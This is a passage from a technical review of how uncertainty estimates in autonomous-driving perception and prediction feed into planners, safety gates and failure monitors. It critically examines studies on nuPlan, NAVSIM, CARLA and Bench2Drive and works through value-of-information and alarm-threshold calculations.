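The closed-loop score combines safety, progress and comfort, and higher is better. Negative log-likelihood penalizes a forecast that gave little probability to what happened. Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Lower is better for these last two metrics.

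At 8 seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is 0.24, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. Its lead at 3 seconds is 0.08, little more than one standard error. HAICU's lead over the constant-velocity predictor at 8 seconds is also little more than one standard error, so it is hard to say that the planner drove better with HAICU, the better of the two learned predictors, than with a straight-line guess. Shah and colleagues point out that many nuPlan scenes contain traffic that moves at a nearly constant velocity.

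### What the comparison leaves open

HAICU ran without class probabilities in this experiment because nuPlan does not supply them. They are the one input that distinguishes it, so its advantage must have come from something it learned in training, or from chance differences between two trained networks. Shah and colleagues attribute the result to the propagation of uncertainty, but the experiment did not test whether live class uncertainty helps a car on the road.

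It also didn't compare a planner that receives uncertainty with one that doesn't, since the planner received a covariance from both learned predictors. The constant-velocity version comes closest to a planner without uncertainty, because its fixed variance gives a standard deviation of only 14 centimeters, even for a car's position 8 seconds ahead. This version outscored the Trajectron++ version at both horizons.

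The proposed mechanism is better calibration, but the evidence for it conflicts. Shah and colleagues rely on negative log-likelihood and on entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is, but neither measures calibration alone. Log-likelihood also depends on accuracy, and a forecast can have low entropy simply because it is overconfident. Expected calibration error, the most direct measure in the study, is slightly better for Trajectron++ at 3 seconds and tied at 8. Shah and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the whole distribution predicts driving better than the accuracy of its central points. That holds between HAICU and Trajectron++, but not for the constant-velocity predictor, which had by far the worst log-likelihood and the second-best driving score.

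The location of Trajectron++'s ellipses probably affected the score more than their size. The entropies imply that its typical ellipse at 8 seconds covered about 6.5 times the area of HAICU's, and the car made only 43 percent of the human driver's progress, so it may have got stuck behind the larger ellipses. But in another experiment, Shah and colleagues cut Trajectron++'s covariances to a quarter, which brings the typical area to about 1.6 times HAICU's, and the score rose only to 0.58. In one scene that the paper illustrates, Trajectron++ missed a trailing car's right turn, while HAICU gave the turn growing probability as the car neared the intersection.

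### Too much uncertainty and too little

In the covariance experiment, HAICU's version of the planner scored 0.73 with the covariances unchanged. Shrinking them to a third raised the score to 0.77, and multiplying them by five lowered it to 0.64. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that HAICU's forecasts were too cautious.

The gain of 0.04 from shrinking the covariances is smaller than its standard error, and the score at one half was 0.71, lower than at either neighboring setting. The horizon was presumably 8 seconds again, because Trajectron++ scored 0.56 here with unchanged covariances, close to its earlier 8-second result. If so, the same HAICU configuration scored 0.79 in one experiment and 0.73 in the other, and that difference of 0.06 is larger than the gain from shrinking.

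Even a real gain would not necessarily mean that the predictor was too cautious, because the keep-out rule is stricter than its stated limit. With $p$ at 95 percent, 5 percent of the probability lies outside the ellipse, but it is spread around all sides and the car is on only one of them. A car that just touches the ellipse has at most a 0.7 percent chance of hitting that vehicle at that moment. (The region is the smallest that avoids every position in the ellipse. This is a stronger requirement than guaranteeing the limit, although Shah and colleagues describe the region as the smallest that guarantees it.) Shrinking the covariance to about 45 percent of its value would raise the worst-case chance to the permitted 5 percent. A planner of this kind could therefore drive better with understated uncertainty even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated.

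That makes it hard to tune the predictor or the planner alone. An engineer who saw the score rise might shrink a sound predictor's covariance to compensate for a cautious planner, and every other component that used the same covariance would then underestimate the uncertainty.

Greater uncertainty can also make a planner less cautious. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) studies a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. It links overconfident estimates to safety violations and underconfident ones to two different failures. In the first, freezing, the planner finds no path safe enough. In the second, probability dilution, the forecast spreads a pedestrian's possible position over such a large area that the risk at any one spot drops below the limit, and the planner drives straight through.

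A planner for robots in crowds shows how dilution arises. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, require the robot to keep a distance $d$ from each pedestrian, measured in standard deviations, such that

$$d^2 \ge -2\ln\left(\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma)}\;\frac{p_{\text{col}}}{A_{\text{col}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{col}}$ is the permitted collision probability and $A_{\text{col}}$ is the area in which the two would touch. Suppose that area is 1 square meter and the limit is 5 percent. If the pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of half a meter in every direction, the robot must stay 1.1 meters away. At 1 meter the required distance grows to 1.5 meters. At 1.8 meters it is zero, and the rule no longer protects the pedestrian at all. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues add a fixed minimum distance, which still applies when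 this happens.

Under Shah and colleagues' rule, by contrast, more uncertainty always enlarges the forbidden area. The same estimate can make one reasonable planner stop and another proceed.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also tested calibration more cleanly than the nuPlan study did. They kept each predictor's architecture and changed only its training objective, so that the true positions would fall inside the predicted confidence regions as often as the stated confidence levels implied. They then placed a simulated robot in 268 scenarios drawn from recordings of real crowds. The robot planned better with the recalibrated predictors. This supports the idea that calibrated uncertainty estimates help a planner, although a robot moving among pedestrians travels much more slowly than a car and follows simpler rules.

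### What the planner does with the estimate

An older experiment varied the planner's response to uncertainty directly. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five versions of one driving system on scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. All five used Trajectron++ to forecast the nearest vehicle's motion. The baseline did not use uncertainty, and the other four combined two ways of measuring it with two ways of responding to it.

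The first measure is the spread of the most likely forecast. The second is how evenly probability is divided among the competing forecasts, and it is high when a car is equally likely to turn or go straight. Deglurkar and colleagues scaled both to a value $\sigma$ between 0 and 1.

The planner picks the path with the lowest total cost, which adds up terms for collisions, distance to the goal, straying from the lane and control effort. One response widens the safety margin by weighting collisions more heavily as uncertainty grows:

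$$e^{k\sigma}\,C_{\text{collision}} + C_{\text{goal}} + C_{\text{lane}} + C_{\text{effort}}$$

The other falls back on staying in the lane:

$$\sigma\,(C_{\text{collision}} + C_{\text{goal}}) + \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,(C_{\text{lane}} + C_{\text{effort}})$$

To measure robustness, they corrupted the forecast vehicle's recent history with errors in acceleration and steering, then calculated the share of possible errors for which the average cost stayed below a limit. They calculated this share once with the planner's own overall cost and once with a safety cost that measures only how close the planned path comes to another road user.

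| Design | Overall robustness | Overall cost | Safety robustness | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.092 | 1.44 | 0.036 | 0.46 |
| Spread of top forecast, wider margin | 0.0 | −0.76 | 0.036 | 0.38 |
| Spread of top forecast, lane keeping | 1.0 | −0.49 | 0.0 | 7.77 |
| Split between forecasts, wider margin | 0.084 | 2.90 | 0.073 | −2.63 |
| Split between forecasts, lane keeping | 1.0 | −0.19 | 0.0 | 8.28 |

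The costs are in hundredths, relative to the same system with perfect forecasts and no added errors, and lower is better. Lane keeping got the best possible robustness on the overall cost and the worst possible on safety. Deglurkar and colleagues read the first result as evidence that lane keeping is an effective fallback when inputs contain large errors, but the safety result makes that doubtful. If a planner gives little weight to the other vehicle's forecast, its plans stay stable when the forecast is wrong, but it also hardly responds to the vehicle. It still does well on the overall cost because several of the terms concern lane position and smooth control.

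The formula may have made matters worse. The text describes a planner that gives the collision term less weight as uncertainty grows. But in the printed formula, the weight on collisions relative to lane keeping is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which never exceeds a quarter of its normal value and falls to zero when there is no uncertainty. If the code matched the formula, the planner gave collisions too little weight even when forecasts were good.

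None of the four uncertainty-aware designs beat the baseline on both robustness measures. The design with the best safety result measured how much forecasts disagreed and used a wider margin in response. Using lane keeping in response to the same measure gave the worst safety result of all. The differences are small, however. If the distances are in meters, the best and worst safety results are about 11 centimeters apart. The study scored each plan separately, so it doesn't show how these differences would affect a whole drive.

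### End-to-end planners

An end-to-end planner can learn how to respond to uncertainty instead of using a hand-written cost function. *UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added this ability to two existing planners. For each vehicle and road marking, the modified network outputs the corner points of its outline and a spread for each point. It then mixes these spreads back into the features it uses for planning.

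UniUncer also has an "uncertainty-aware gate", which multiplies stored information about the past, such as the car's earlier speeds or features from earlier camera frames, by weights between 0 and 1. The planner then uses the weighted version. Despite its name, the gate can't block a plan or brake the car.

Gao and colleagues first tested it open-loop on nuScenes with a modified version of a planner called SparseDrive. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.61 to 0.57 meters, and the collision rate fell from 0.08 to 0.07 percent. They also tested the components separately. Adding only uncertainty about the road map changed neither figure. Adding only uncertainty about other vehicles produced the whole improvement in distance but raised the collision rate to 0.11 percent. With both kinds, the rate was 0.09 percent, and it dropped below the baseline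 only after they added the weighting of past information. A change of 0.01 percentage points is one planned collision in 10,000, so the ranking could easily be noise. The results do show that a planner can get closer to the human path without getting safer.

The second test used NAVSIM v2, a benchmark its makers call pseudo closed-loop. Its first stage uses recorded scenes, and its second uses artificially rendered views of situations that the original car never recorded. Gao and colleagues modified another planner, DiffusionDrive, and raised its total score on a hard subset from 25.9 to 28.7 out of 100. The first-stage score fell from 65.5 to 64.1, while the second-stage score rose from 39.6 to 43.4. They suggest that visual flaws in the rendered scenes confuse perception, which is where uncertainty should help most. This explanation is plausible, but it means the benefit appeared only on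 images with defects that a real camera would not produce.

Uncertainty about vehicles accounted for 0.8 points of the 2.8-point gain, and the weighting of past information accounted for the other 2.0. The weighting component uses both ordinary scene features and uncertainty, and Gao and colleagues did not test it with the ordinary features alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from better use of past information rather than from uncertainty.

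*SUPER-AD* also builds on DiffusionDrive. On a subset of difficult and safety-critical recorded scenes, it scored 69.7 against DiffusionDrive's 66.2, even though it used only cameras and DiffusionDrive also had lidar. The advantage lies in the hard cases, since the two were almost level over the full set of test scenes, at 84.3 and 84.0. The complete system also includes a training term that encourages the car to follow its lane. Adding uncertainty to the drivable-area map raised the score by 2.0 points with that term and 2.6 points without it, and this consistency makes it one of the better-isolated effects among the end-to-end systems. However, the test is non-reactive, meaning that other vehicles follow their recorded tracks whatever the car does, and the benchmark scores only a few seconds of planned motion at a time.

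### How much an offline score reveals

*UniUncer* and *SUPER-AD* therefore support propagation only to the extent that such scores predict real driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives structural reasons why they might not. A recorded drive contains only situations that a careful human got into, and a planner in control can get into others. Scoring a plan by its distance from the human path also penalizes equally good alternatives, such as passing a parked van a second later.

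In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network that differed in size, sensors, length of training and the share of units switched off during the test. They scored each variant offline, then had it drive 36 routes, averaging 1.5 kilometers each, in the CARLA simulator. The simulator's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

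Two offline measures that earlier research had recommended predicted the driving score poorly. The first counts how often the network and the human disagree on whether to steer left, straight or right, and its correlation with the score was 0.22. The second counts steering errors larger than a tenth of the human's steering angle, and its correlation was 0.56, which accounts for less than a third of the variation between networks.

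Aich and colleagues did better by using uncertainty in the scoring. They estimated each network's uncertainty with dropout and gave more weight to errors where it was high. The correlation rose to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they replaced dropout with an ensemble. Errors made under high epistemic uncertainty evidently matter more for driving than other errors, as the case for propagation assumes. The result may be inflated because they tuned the weights of the combined measure and created some of the 82 variants with dropout, the same technique that supplies the uncertainty. They also drove small robotic vehicles outdoors and on a test floor. On the longer outdoor routes, error without the uncertainty weighting correlated better with the driving score.

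NAVSIM's score may be a better guide to how well a planner drives than distance from the human path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for planners that had taken both an offline test and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. For seven planners, the rank correlation between path distance and driving score was −0.36. Smaller distances tended to go with better driving, as expected, but a correlation that weak could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven, 0.73 meters, but the second-worst driving score. UniUncer's 4-centimeter improvement on nuScenes is therefore very weak evidence of how it would drive.

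For eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation between those scores and closed-loop results was 0.90. Aich and colleagues got a weaker result for NAVSIM's score in their own simulations, which compared variants of one network rather than different designs. The exceptions matter especially for uncertainty-aware planners. SafeDrive led the eight on every safety measure in NAVSIM and came third overall, but it fell to fifth in closed loop because it drove too cautiously. NAVSIM plays back recorded traffic and has no separate penalty for slow driving, so it tends to favor caution. UniUncer and SUPER-AD both raised their total scores on the hard scenes while making slightly less progress, so their gains could shrink in traffic that reacts to a hesitant car.

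### A closed-loop test of competing interpretations

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, did test an end-to-end system on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes. Their system uses a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, to keep four written interpretations of the scene at once. For a cyclist near a crosswalk, each might imply a different maneuver: go straight, slow down, stop or change lanes. When a new camera frame arrives, the model revises each interpretation $k$, gives it a score $s_k$ for how well it fits the image, and updates its weight:

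$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{s_k/b}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{s_j/b}}$$

The constant $b$ sets how strongly the scores count. An interpretation gains weight as it keeps fitting the evidence, and the software regenerates near-duplicates so that the four interpretations stay distinct. A second network then plans the path from a weighted blend of all four. In Shi and colleagues' cyclist example, the weights began equal and ended at 0.78 for slowing down and 0.22 for stopping.

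The driving score was 81.4, up from 68.5 for the same system with a single interpretation, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from 41 to 54 percent. The largest gains came where other people's intentions were unclear. Success at giving way rose from 30 to 70 percent, and the driving score at intersections without signals rose by 20 points. But the success rate at intersections with signals fell from 12 to 4 percent.

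These are large effects, and they come from driving in which errors could build up. It is less clear that the uncertainty estimates caused them. Shi and colleagues state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. They showed that the weights improve the choice of maneuver, which matched an expert's in 93 percent of frames, compared with 78 percent when the weights were equal. But they did not report a drive with four equally weighted interpretations, so the benefit of tracking uncertainty cannot be separated from the benefit of considering more options. With two interpretations, going straight and stopping, the driving score was 70.0. Most of the improvement coincided with the addition of slowing down and changing lanes, which the smaller set initially lacked.

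The car also drove more slowly. Its efficiency score, which reflects speed, fell from 134.8 to 114.8. Under the scoring rules that Shi and colleagues followed, slow driving does not lower the main score. Wang and colleagues cite a planner that scores 73.9 under those rules and 65.9 under a version that penalizes slowness. When Shi and colleagues added their method to other driving models, including SimLingo, they got unstable results, which they suspect were related to the underlying networks or their earlier training.

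## Which uncertainties should change the car's decision?

A gate that compares $u$ with a threshold can slow the car because of uncertainty that is irrelevant to its path. It can also let a plan through because perception is wrongly confident that the lane is clear. *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, raises both problems with systems that use perception uncertainty as a trigger.

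Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) point out in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that a confident wrong prediction can create a hazard, while an unconfident right one makes the system less available. Engineers can reduce the hesitation by raising $\tau$, but no useful setting catches an error with low uncertainty. Farn Wang (2025) calls such errors silent failures. A separate check can evidently catch many of them. Wang's framework, FAME, which combines formal methods with runtime monitoring, detected 93.5 percent of the critical safety violations that had been silent in a driving perception system.

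### What it is worth to resolve a doubt

Decision theory has a standard way to measure whether a doubt matters. Let $\omega$ be the true state of the scene, $a$ an action open to the car, and $C(a,\omega)$ the cost of that action in that scene. The value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_\omega[C(a,\omega)] - \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\min_a C(a,\omega)\right]$$

The value of resolving an uncertainty is the expected loss if the car picks the best action now, minus the expected loss if it learns the truth before picking. This value is zero when the same action is best in every scene the car considers possible. Looking again is worthwhile only if this value exceeds the expected loss from looking, including any caused by the delay.

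Suppose a pale shape lies on the road ahead, and the car's perception system gives it an 80 percent chance of being an empty plastic bag and a 20 percent chance of being a lump of concrete. Driving on carries a penalty of 0 if it is a bag and 100 if it is concrete. Braking hard carries a penalty of 10 either way, because it delays the trip and a following car might hit this one. The average penalty for driving on is therefore 20, so the car should brake. If the car could identify the object first, it would brake only for concrete, and the average penalty would fall from 10 to 2, which makes the value of information 8.

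If the same shape is in a field beside the road, the classifier's uncertainty is unchanged, but driving on does no harm whatever the shape is. Identifying it can't change the car's action, so the value of information is zero.

Even on the road, the value doesn't follow the amount of uncertainty:

| Chance that the object is concrete | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Cost after identifying it | Value of information |
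|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The classifier is least certain at 50 percent, but more information is worth most at 10 percent, where driving on and braking have the same expected cost. At 100 percent, more information is worth nothing, even though the car must brake. The value of information therefore shows when the car should look again. To decide whether to block a plan, a gate has to compare the plan's expected cost (second column) with the fallback's (third column).

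The formula also depends on calibrated probabilities. If the perception system assigns a 1 percent chance to concrete when the true frequency is 20 percent, the car will compute a value of 0.9 and drive on, even though the true expected loss from driving on is 20.

### How SIGMA decides when to ask

SIGMA, the system that Chen and colleagues describe, applies this idea to a car with a fast onboard system and a slow vision-language model in the cloud. The cloud model can identify objects that the onboard detector does not know. (The same reasoning would apply if the slow source were a person giving remote assistance.) SIGMA works as follows:

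1. The onboard detector flags any object with a confidence score below 0.8 as possibly unknown. A second detector estimates each object's position and size, with a variance for each.
2. The software builds a cautious scene by enlarging every object until it covers the true position with a chosen probability.
3. It samples other plausible scenes by shifting the objects at random, in line with their position uncertainty.
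4. The planner finds its cheapest path through the cautious scene and through each sampled one. The cost $J$ counts departures from a reference path, control effort and abrupt changes in control. Every path must avoid the objects in its scene.
5. The software averages the relative saving over the sampled scenes, which gives the expected planning gain (EPG).
6. It subtracts a charge for the cloud call and another for the expected delay. It makes the call only if the remainder exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the first obstacle that might require a decision.
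7. The cloud model recommends keeping the lane, moving left or moving right, and the software turns this into a new reference path. The car adopts it only if it arrives in time, stays on drivable road, fits the car's current state and gives the planner a solvable problem. The onboard planner remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ for the cautious scene and $\mathcal{C}(\xi)$ for a sampled one,

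$$\text{EPG} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{J(\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}) - J(\mathcal{C}(\xi))}{J(\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})}\right]$$

If the path through the cautious scene has a cost of 10, and the paths through three equally likely sampled scenes have costs of 10, 7 and 4, the cost falls by 0, 30 and 60 percent. The expected gain is the average of these, 30 percent.

Chen and colleagues describe EPG as an approximation of the value of information, but it leaves some of that value out. Since the baseline is already cautious, EPG mostly measures what the car could save by being less cautious. A sampled scene that is harder to drive through than the cautious baseline lowers the score, although finding out about a danger can be the best reason to look again. The sampled scenes differ only in where the objects are, whereas the cloud model's main contribution is to identify them. The method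 accounts for doubt about identity through the confidence flag in the first step, which is the kind of general signal it was meant to improve on.

### What the CARLA tests compared

Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA in the CARLA simulator with two baselines, one that never called the cloud and treated unknown objects as obstacles, and one that called the cloud every 5 seconds. The first route was about 110 meters long, with seven vehicles that the onboard detector could recognize and four objects that it couldn't: two traffic cones, a barrier and a trash can. A second set of runs used a lower speed and zero, one or two unknown objects. The last scenario was a crossroads with a doghouse and a moving Cybertruck, neither of which the detector could recognize.

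| Average finish time in seconds | Never calls the cloud | Calls every 5 seconds | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route, four unknown objects | 25.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| Slower runs, no unknown objects | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Slower runs, one unknown object | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Slower runs, two unknown objects | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| Crossroads | Never finished | 23.4 | 17.3 |

SIGMA's largest gain came at the crossroads, where it called the cloud again while following the truck and received a path for overtaking it. The car on the fixed schedule stayed behind the truck. In the slower runs, SIGMA was faster than the fixed schedule only when there were two unknown objects. Its success rate there was close to 100 percent, more than 6 percent above the next best, which amounts to about two of the 30 runs.

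The paper reports that SIGMA cut unnecessary cloud calls by 50 percent, based on the first route, where SIGMA made two calls and the fixed schedule made four. Timing clearly mattered on that route, because a 5.5-second schedule finished in 23.5 seconds, closing about a third of the gap between the 5-second schedule's finishing time and SIGMA's.

Neither baseline called the cloud in response to low confidence. The tests therefore show that SIGMA's timing can work better than calling on a timer, but they don't test the claim that planning gain is a better trigger than perception uncertainty. The four unknown objects on the first route stood in two clusters, so a system that called the cloud whenever it flagged low confidence might also have made about two calls.

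### An alarm for harmful mistakes only

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) compared a general signal with one tied to the plan. The paper describes an alarm for prediction errors that ignores the harmless ones. Suppose the software predicts that another car will stay in its lane. The alarm should sound if that car turns into the automated vehicle's lane, but not if it turns the other way. The prediction is equally wrong in both cases, but the second makes planning easier.

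To tell these cases apart, the software samples $M$ possible futures for each road user and computes the planner's cost in each. It then recomputes the cost from the latest perception data. The alarm sounds if this observed cost is at least as high as all but $n$ of the sampled costs. With $M = 59$ and $n = 0$, it sounds only when the observed cost is at least as high as every sampled cost. The chance that such an alarm is false, meaning that the cost was not in the worst 5 percent of the predicted range, is below 5 percent. The calculation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because it reuses costs the planner has already computed.

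Farid and colleagues tested the alarm on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving from nuPlan, after labeling the harmful prediction errors by hand. They compared it with several other alarms, including a plain likelihood alarm, which sounds whenever a road user does something the predictor had assigned a low probability.

| Alarm | Ranking score | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
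| Planning cost | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

This is direct evidence for the objection, at least for prediction. The likelihood alarm raised far more false alarms than the planning-cost alarm and missed more harmful errors. On recordings of human driving with no collisions, the likelihood alarm flagged 58.5 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent for the planning-cost alarm.

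Harmful errors were rare, however, occurring in 3.5 percent of the stretches, so the planning-cost alarm's 8.4 percent false alarm rate means about 2.5 false alarms for each correct one. The likelihood alarm gives about 17. If a gate braked hard at every planning-cost alarm, most of that braking would still be needless. The alarm also comes late, because the observed cost rises only after the other road user has begun to do something unexpected.

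The theoretical guarantee was weaker than the measured results. The proven limits on the false-alarm and miss rates always add up to 100 percent, so a strong guarantee against one gives almost none against the other. When Farid and colleagues set the alarm to keep misses below 5 percent, it missed 13.9 percent of the errors that people had labeled harmful. The worst 5 percent of predicted costs did not match what the labelers considered harmful.

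### What a missed object does to the plan

Perception failures need a different test, because the planner can't compute the risk of hitting an object that perception missed. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, a monitor reports a likely perception failure, and the software builds an alternative scene consistent with that report. It then measures how much riskier the plan is in the alternative scene than in the one perception first produced. A large perception error that doesn't affect the plan gets a low score. In nuPlan tests, this method's F1 score was double that of the best baseline.

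In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network, SPARQ, to approximate the calculation, which was too slow to run while driving. They took recorded scenes, usually deleted one road user, and let a planner choose paths through the reduced scene. They scored those paths in the full scene, using a ranked list of rules with collision avoidance at the top. SPARQ learned from these examples to classify a plan as safe, risky or safety-critical, given the reduced scene and the missing road user's position and motion.

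SPARQ can check about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds, so it can also look for a replacement when it rejects the original. It caught 92 percent of the safety-critical plans, and 72 percent of the plans that it called safety-critical really were. The most cautious comparison method checked whether a plan crossed any place that the missed vehicle could physically reach. It caught 99 percent, but only 30 percent of its warnings were correct. In two scenes that Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate, this kind of worst-case check would have allowed nothing except a full stop, while SPARQ found a lane change in one and a way around the missed vehicle in the other. (The second path left the road, which SPARQ classed as risky.)

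SPARQ scores the plan itself, so in principle engineers can attach it to any planner. EPG is less portable because it depends on the planner's cost function, and the same uncertainty can make one planner stop and another proceed.

### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Much research on neural-network monitors tries to detect inputs that differ from the training data, rather than errors or harmful plans. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, because the monitored network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. In an earlier benchmark that the survey cites, most monitors built to detect unfamiliar inputs produced many false alarms and misses when researchers scored them on actual errors.

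Car designers still use unfamiliarity as a trigger. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), when a monitor detects an object outside the training data, it switches the car from AI perception to a simpler, non-AI system. If the AI had handled the object correctly, the car would lose its better perception system unnecessarily. The monitor also records the scene for later training, and unfamiliarity is a much better reason to record a scene than to switch systems.

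Ferreira and colleagues address how to score monitors, and their argument doesn't rule out using unfamiliarity as evidence. A moving car has no correct labels to compare its output with, so any monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error.

Not every error matters. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp, unlike missing a pedestrian, might not change the car's behavior. The danger also depends on the situation, and they cite work showing that an obstacle detector's errors were threats only at certain speeds and distances. They therefore recommend testing the monitor inside the whole system. Engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

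### Objects missing from the system's picture

These methods can overlook hazards that the system hasn't detected, because they compute relevance from the system's own estimate of the scene. In the value-of-information formula, a scene with zero probability contributes nothing, however severe its consequences. SIGMA's samples move objects that the detector has already found, so none of them includes a pedestrian that the detector missed. The confidence flag doesn't solve this problem because it applies only to detected objects, and it caught only 61 percent of the unknown ones in the test set. Farid and colleagues compute the observed cost from perception's estimate of the scene, so an undetected pedestrian doesn't raise that cost.

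SPARQ can account for a missed object only after a separate monitor has located it. In the tests, Chakraborty and colleagues gave SPARQ the missing road user's state directly. The results therefore show how well it evaluates the consequences of a known miss, which may be easier than finding the missed object.

Detecting an object that the main system missed requires independent evidence. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) propose a monitor that checks the system's object list for omissions, and they report that it finds them reliably with very few false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues describe other checks that compare a camera's output with lidar or a second camera. None of these methods needs a merged confidence score.

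The Tempe crash shows how a relevance filter could do harm. The software kept changing its classification of the woman, but until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its predicted paths for her entered the car's path. A filter that considered only those paths would have dismissed the changing classifications as irrelevant until it was too late for the car to stop within its normal braking limits.

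Designers could reduce this problem by adding hypothetical objects to the scenes they test. Chakraborty and colleagues did something similar when they moved an imaginary missed vehicle across a map. SPARQ rated the plan safety-critical when the vehicle was near the car and safe when it was at the edge of the map. A confidence layer could multiply the harm a missed object would cause at each point by the chance that perception has missed one there, so that fog over the car's lane would count for more than fog over a field. It would need a separate estimate of how often the detector misses objects in such conditions, because a detector gives no confidence score to an object it has not detected.

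## How does a gate decide when to override a plan?

Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph) toward a parked van that hides part of the sidewalk, and the confidence layer's signal $u$ starts to rise. The gate must estimate the plan's danger, compare the estimate with a threshold, decide whether to wait for another reading, and choose a fallback. After the car passes the van, the gate must also decide when normal driving can resume.

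### Setting the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability, given the current signal, that carrying out the plan leads to a crash. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of the crash and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of a needless stop, which includes the chance that a following car hits this one. If stopping always prevents the crash, carrying on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. The car should therefore stop when

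$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the gate should stop the car when the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1 percent. A gate that follows this rule will make many needless stops, even if its probability estimates are perfectly accurate.

A gate should use a lower threshold for a milder fallback. Suppose that stopping prevents 90 percent of crashes and slowing prevents half, and that slowing needlessly costs a hundredth as much as stopping needlessly. With the same crash cost, the car should slow down once the crash probability $p$ passes 0.002 percent and stop only above about 0.25 percent. A gate with one threshold and one fallback can't choose between slowing and stopping.

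The rule also applies to $p$, but the gate receives $u$. To choose $\tau$, engineers need records of how often plans went wrong at each level of $u$.

### Ten decisions a second

A gate that checks the plan ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of safe plans, and its errors are independent, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour.

Real hazards are much rarer. Suppose one decision in 10 million, or about one every 278 hours, involves a hazard that only the gate would catch. Even if the gate catches them all, it raises 10,000 false alarms for each real one. After an alarm, $p$ is then about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the 0.1 percent threshold, so the car should not stop. To make stopping worthwhile, engineers would have to cut false alarms to 3.6 an hour without missing any hazards.

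Errors are rarely independent from one reading to the next, because a reflection that causes a false alarm now will probably still cause one a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next reading has a 90 percent chance of being a false alarm too. The car still averages 36 false alarms an hour, but they come in runs of about ten, so there are 3.6 separate episodes an hour. The episodes may also cluster, with none on a clear day and dozens in an hour of fog.

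### The price of waiting

A persistence check, which makes the gate wait for more readings before it acts, removes momentary glitches but does little about sustained errors. If errors are independent and the gate needs three further alarms to confirm the first, a false alarm gets through about once in 28 million hours. With the 90 percent carryover of errors from one reading to the next, 73 percent of false episodes last long enough to pass the check, and the car still stops needlessly 2.6 times an hour.

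Waiting for three more readings takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 15 meters per second travels 4.5 meters. Braking at 7 meters per second squared, the car needs 16 meters to stop. If the obstacle were 16 meters away when the wait began, the car would hit it at about 8 meters per second (18 mph). Uber's one-second pause in the Tempe crash involved the same tradeoff with a longer delay.

Smoothing lets strong evidence through sooner. The gate described by Xu and Sankar keeps a running average of its score,

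$$\bar{s}_t = 0.7\,\bar{s}_{t-1} + 0.3\,s_t$$

and acts when the average reaches 0.35. Starting from zero, a steady score of 0.5 crosses that line on the fourth reading, while a score of 1.2 crosses it immediately.

### Calibrating an alarm on recorded failures

Engineers can set a limit on missed alarms without knowing how the scores are distributed. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, adapted conformal prediction to a driver alarm. In outline, the method works as follows:

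1. Collect $N$ recorded situations that became dangerous, and note the danger score that the software gave each one beforehand.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, and sound the alarm for any new score at or above it.

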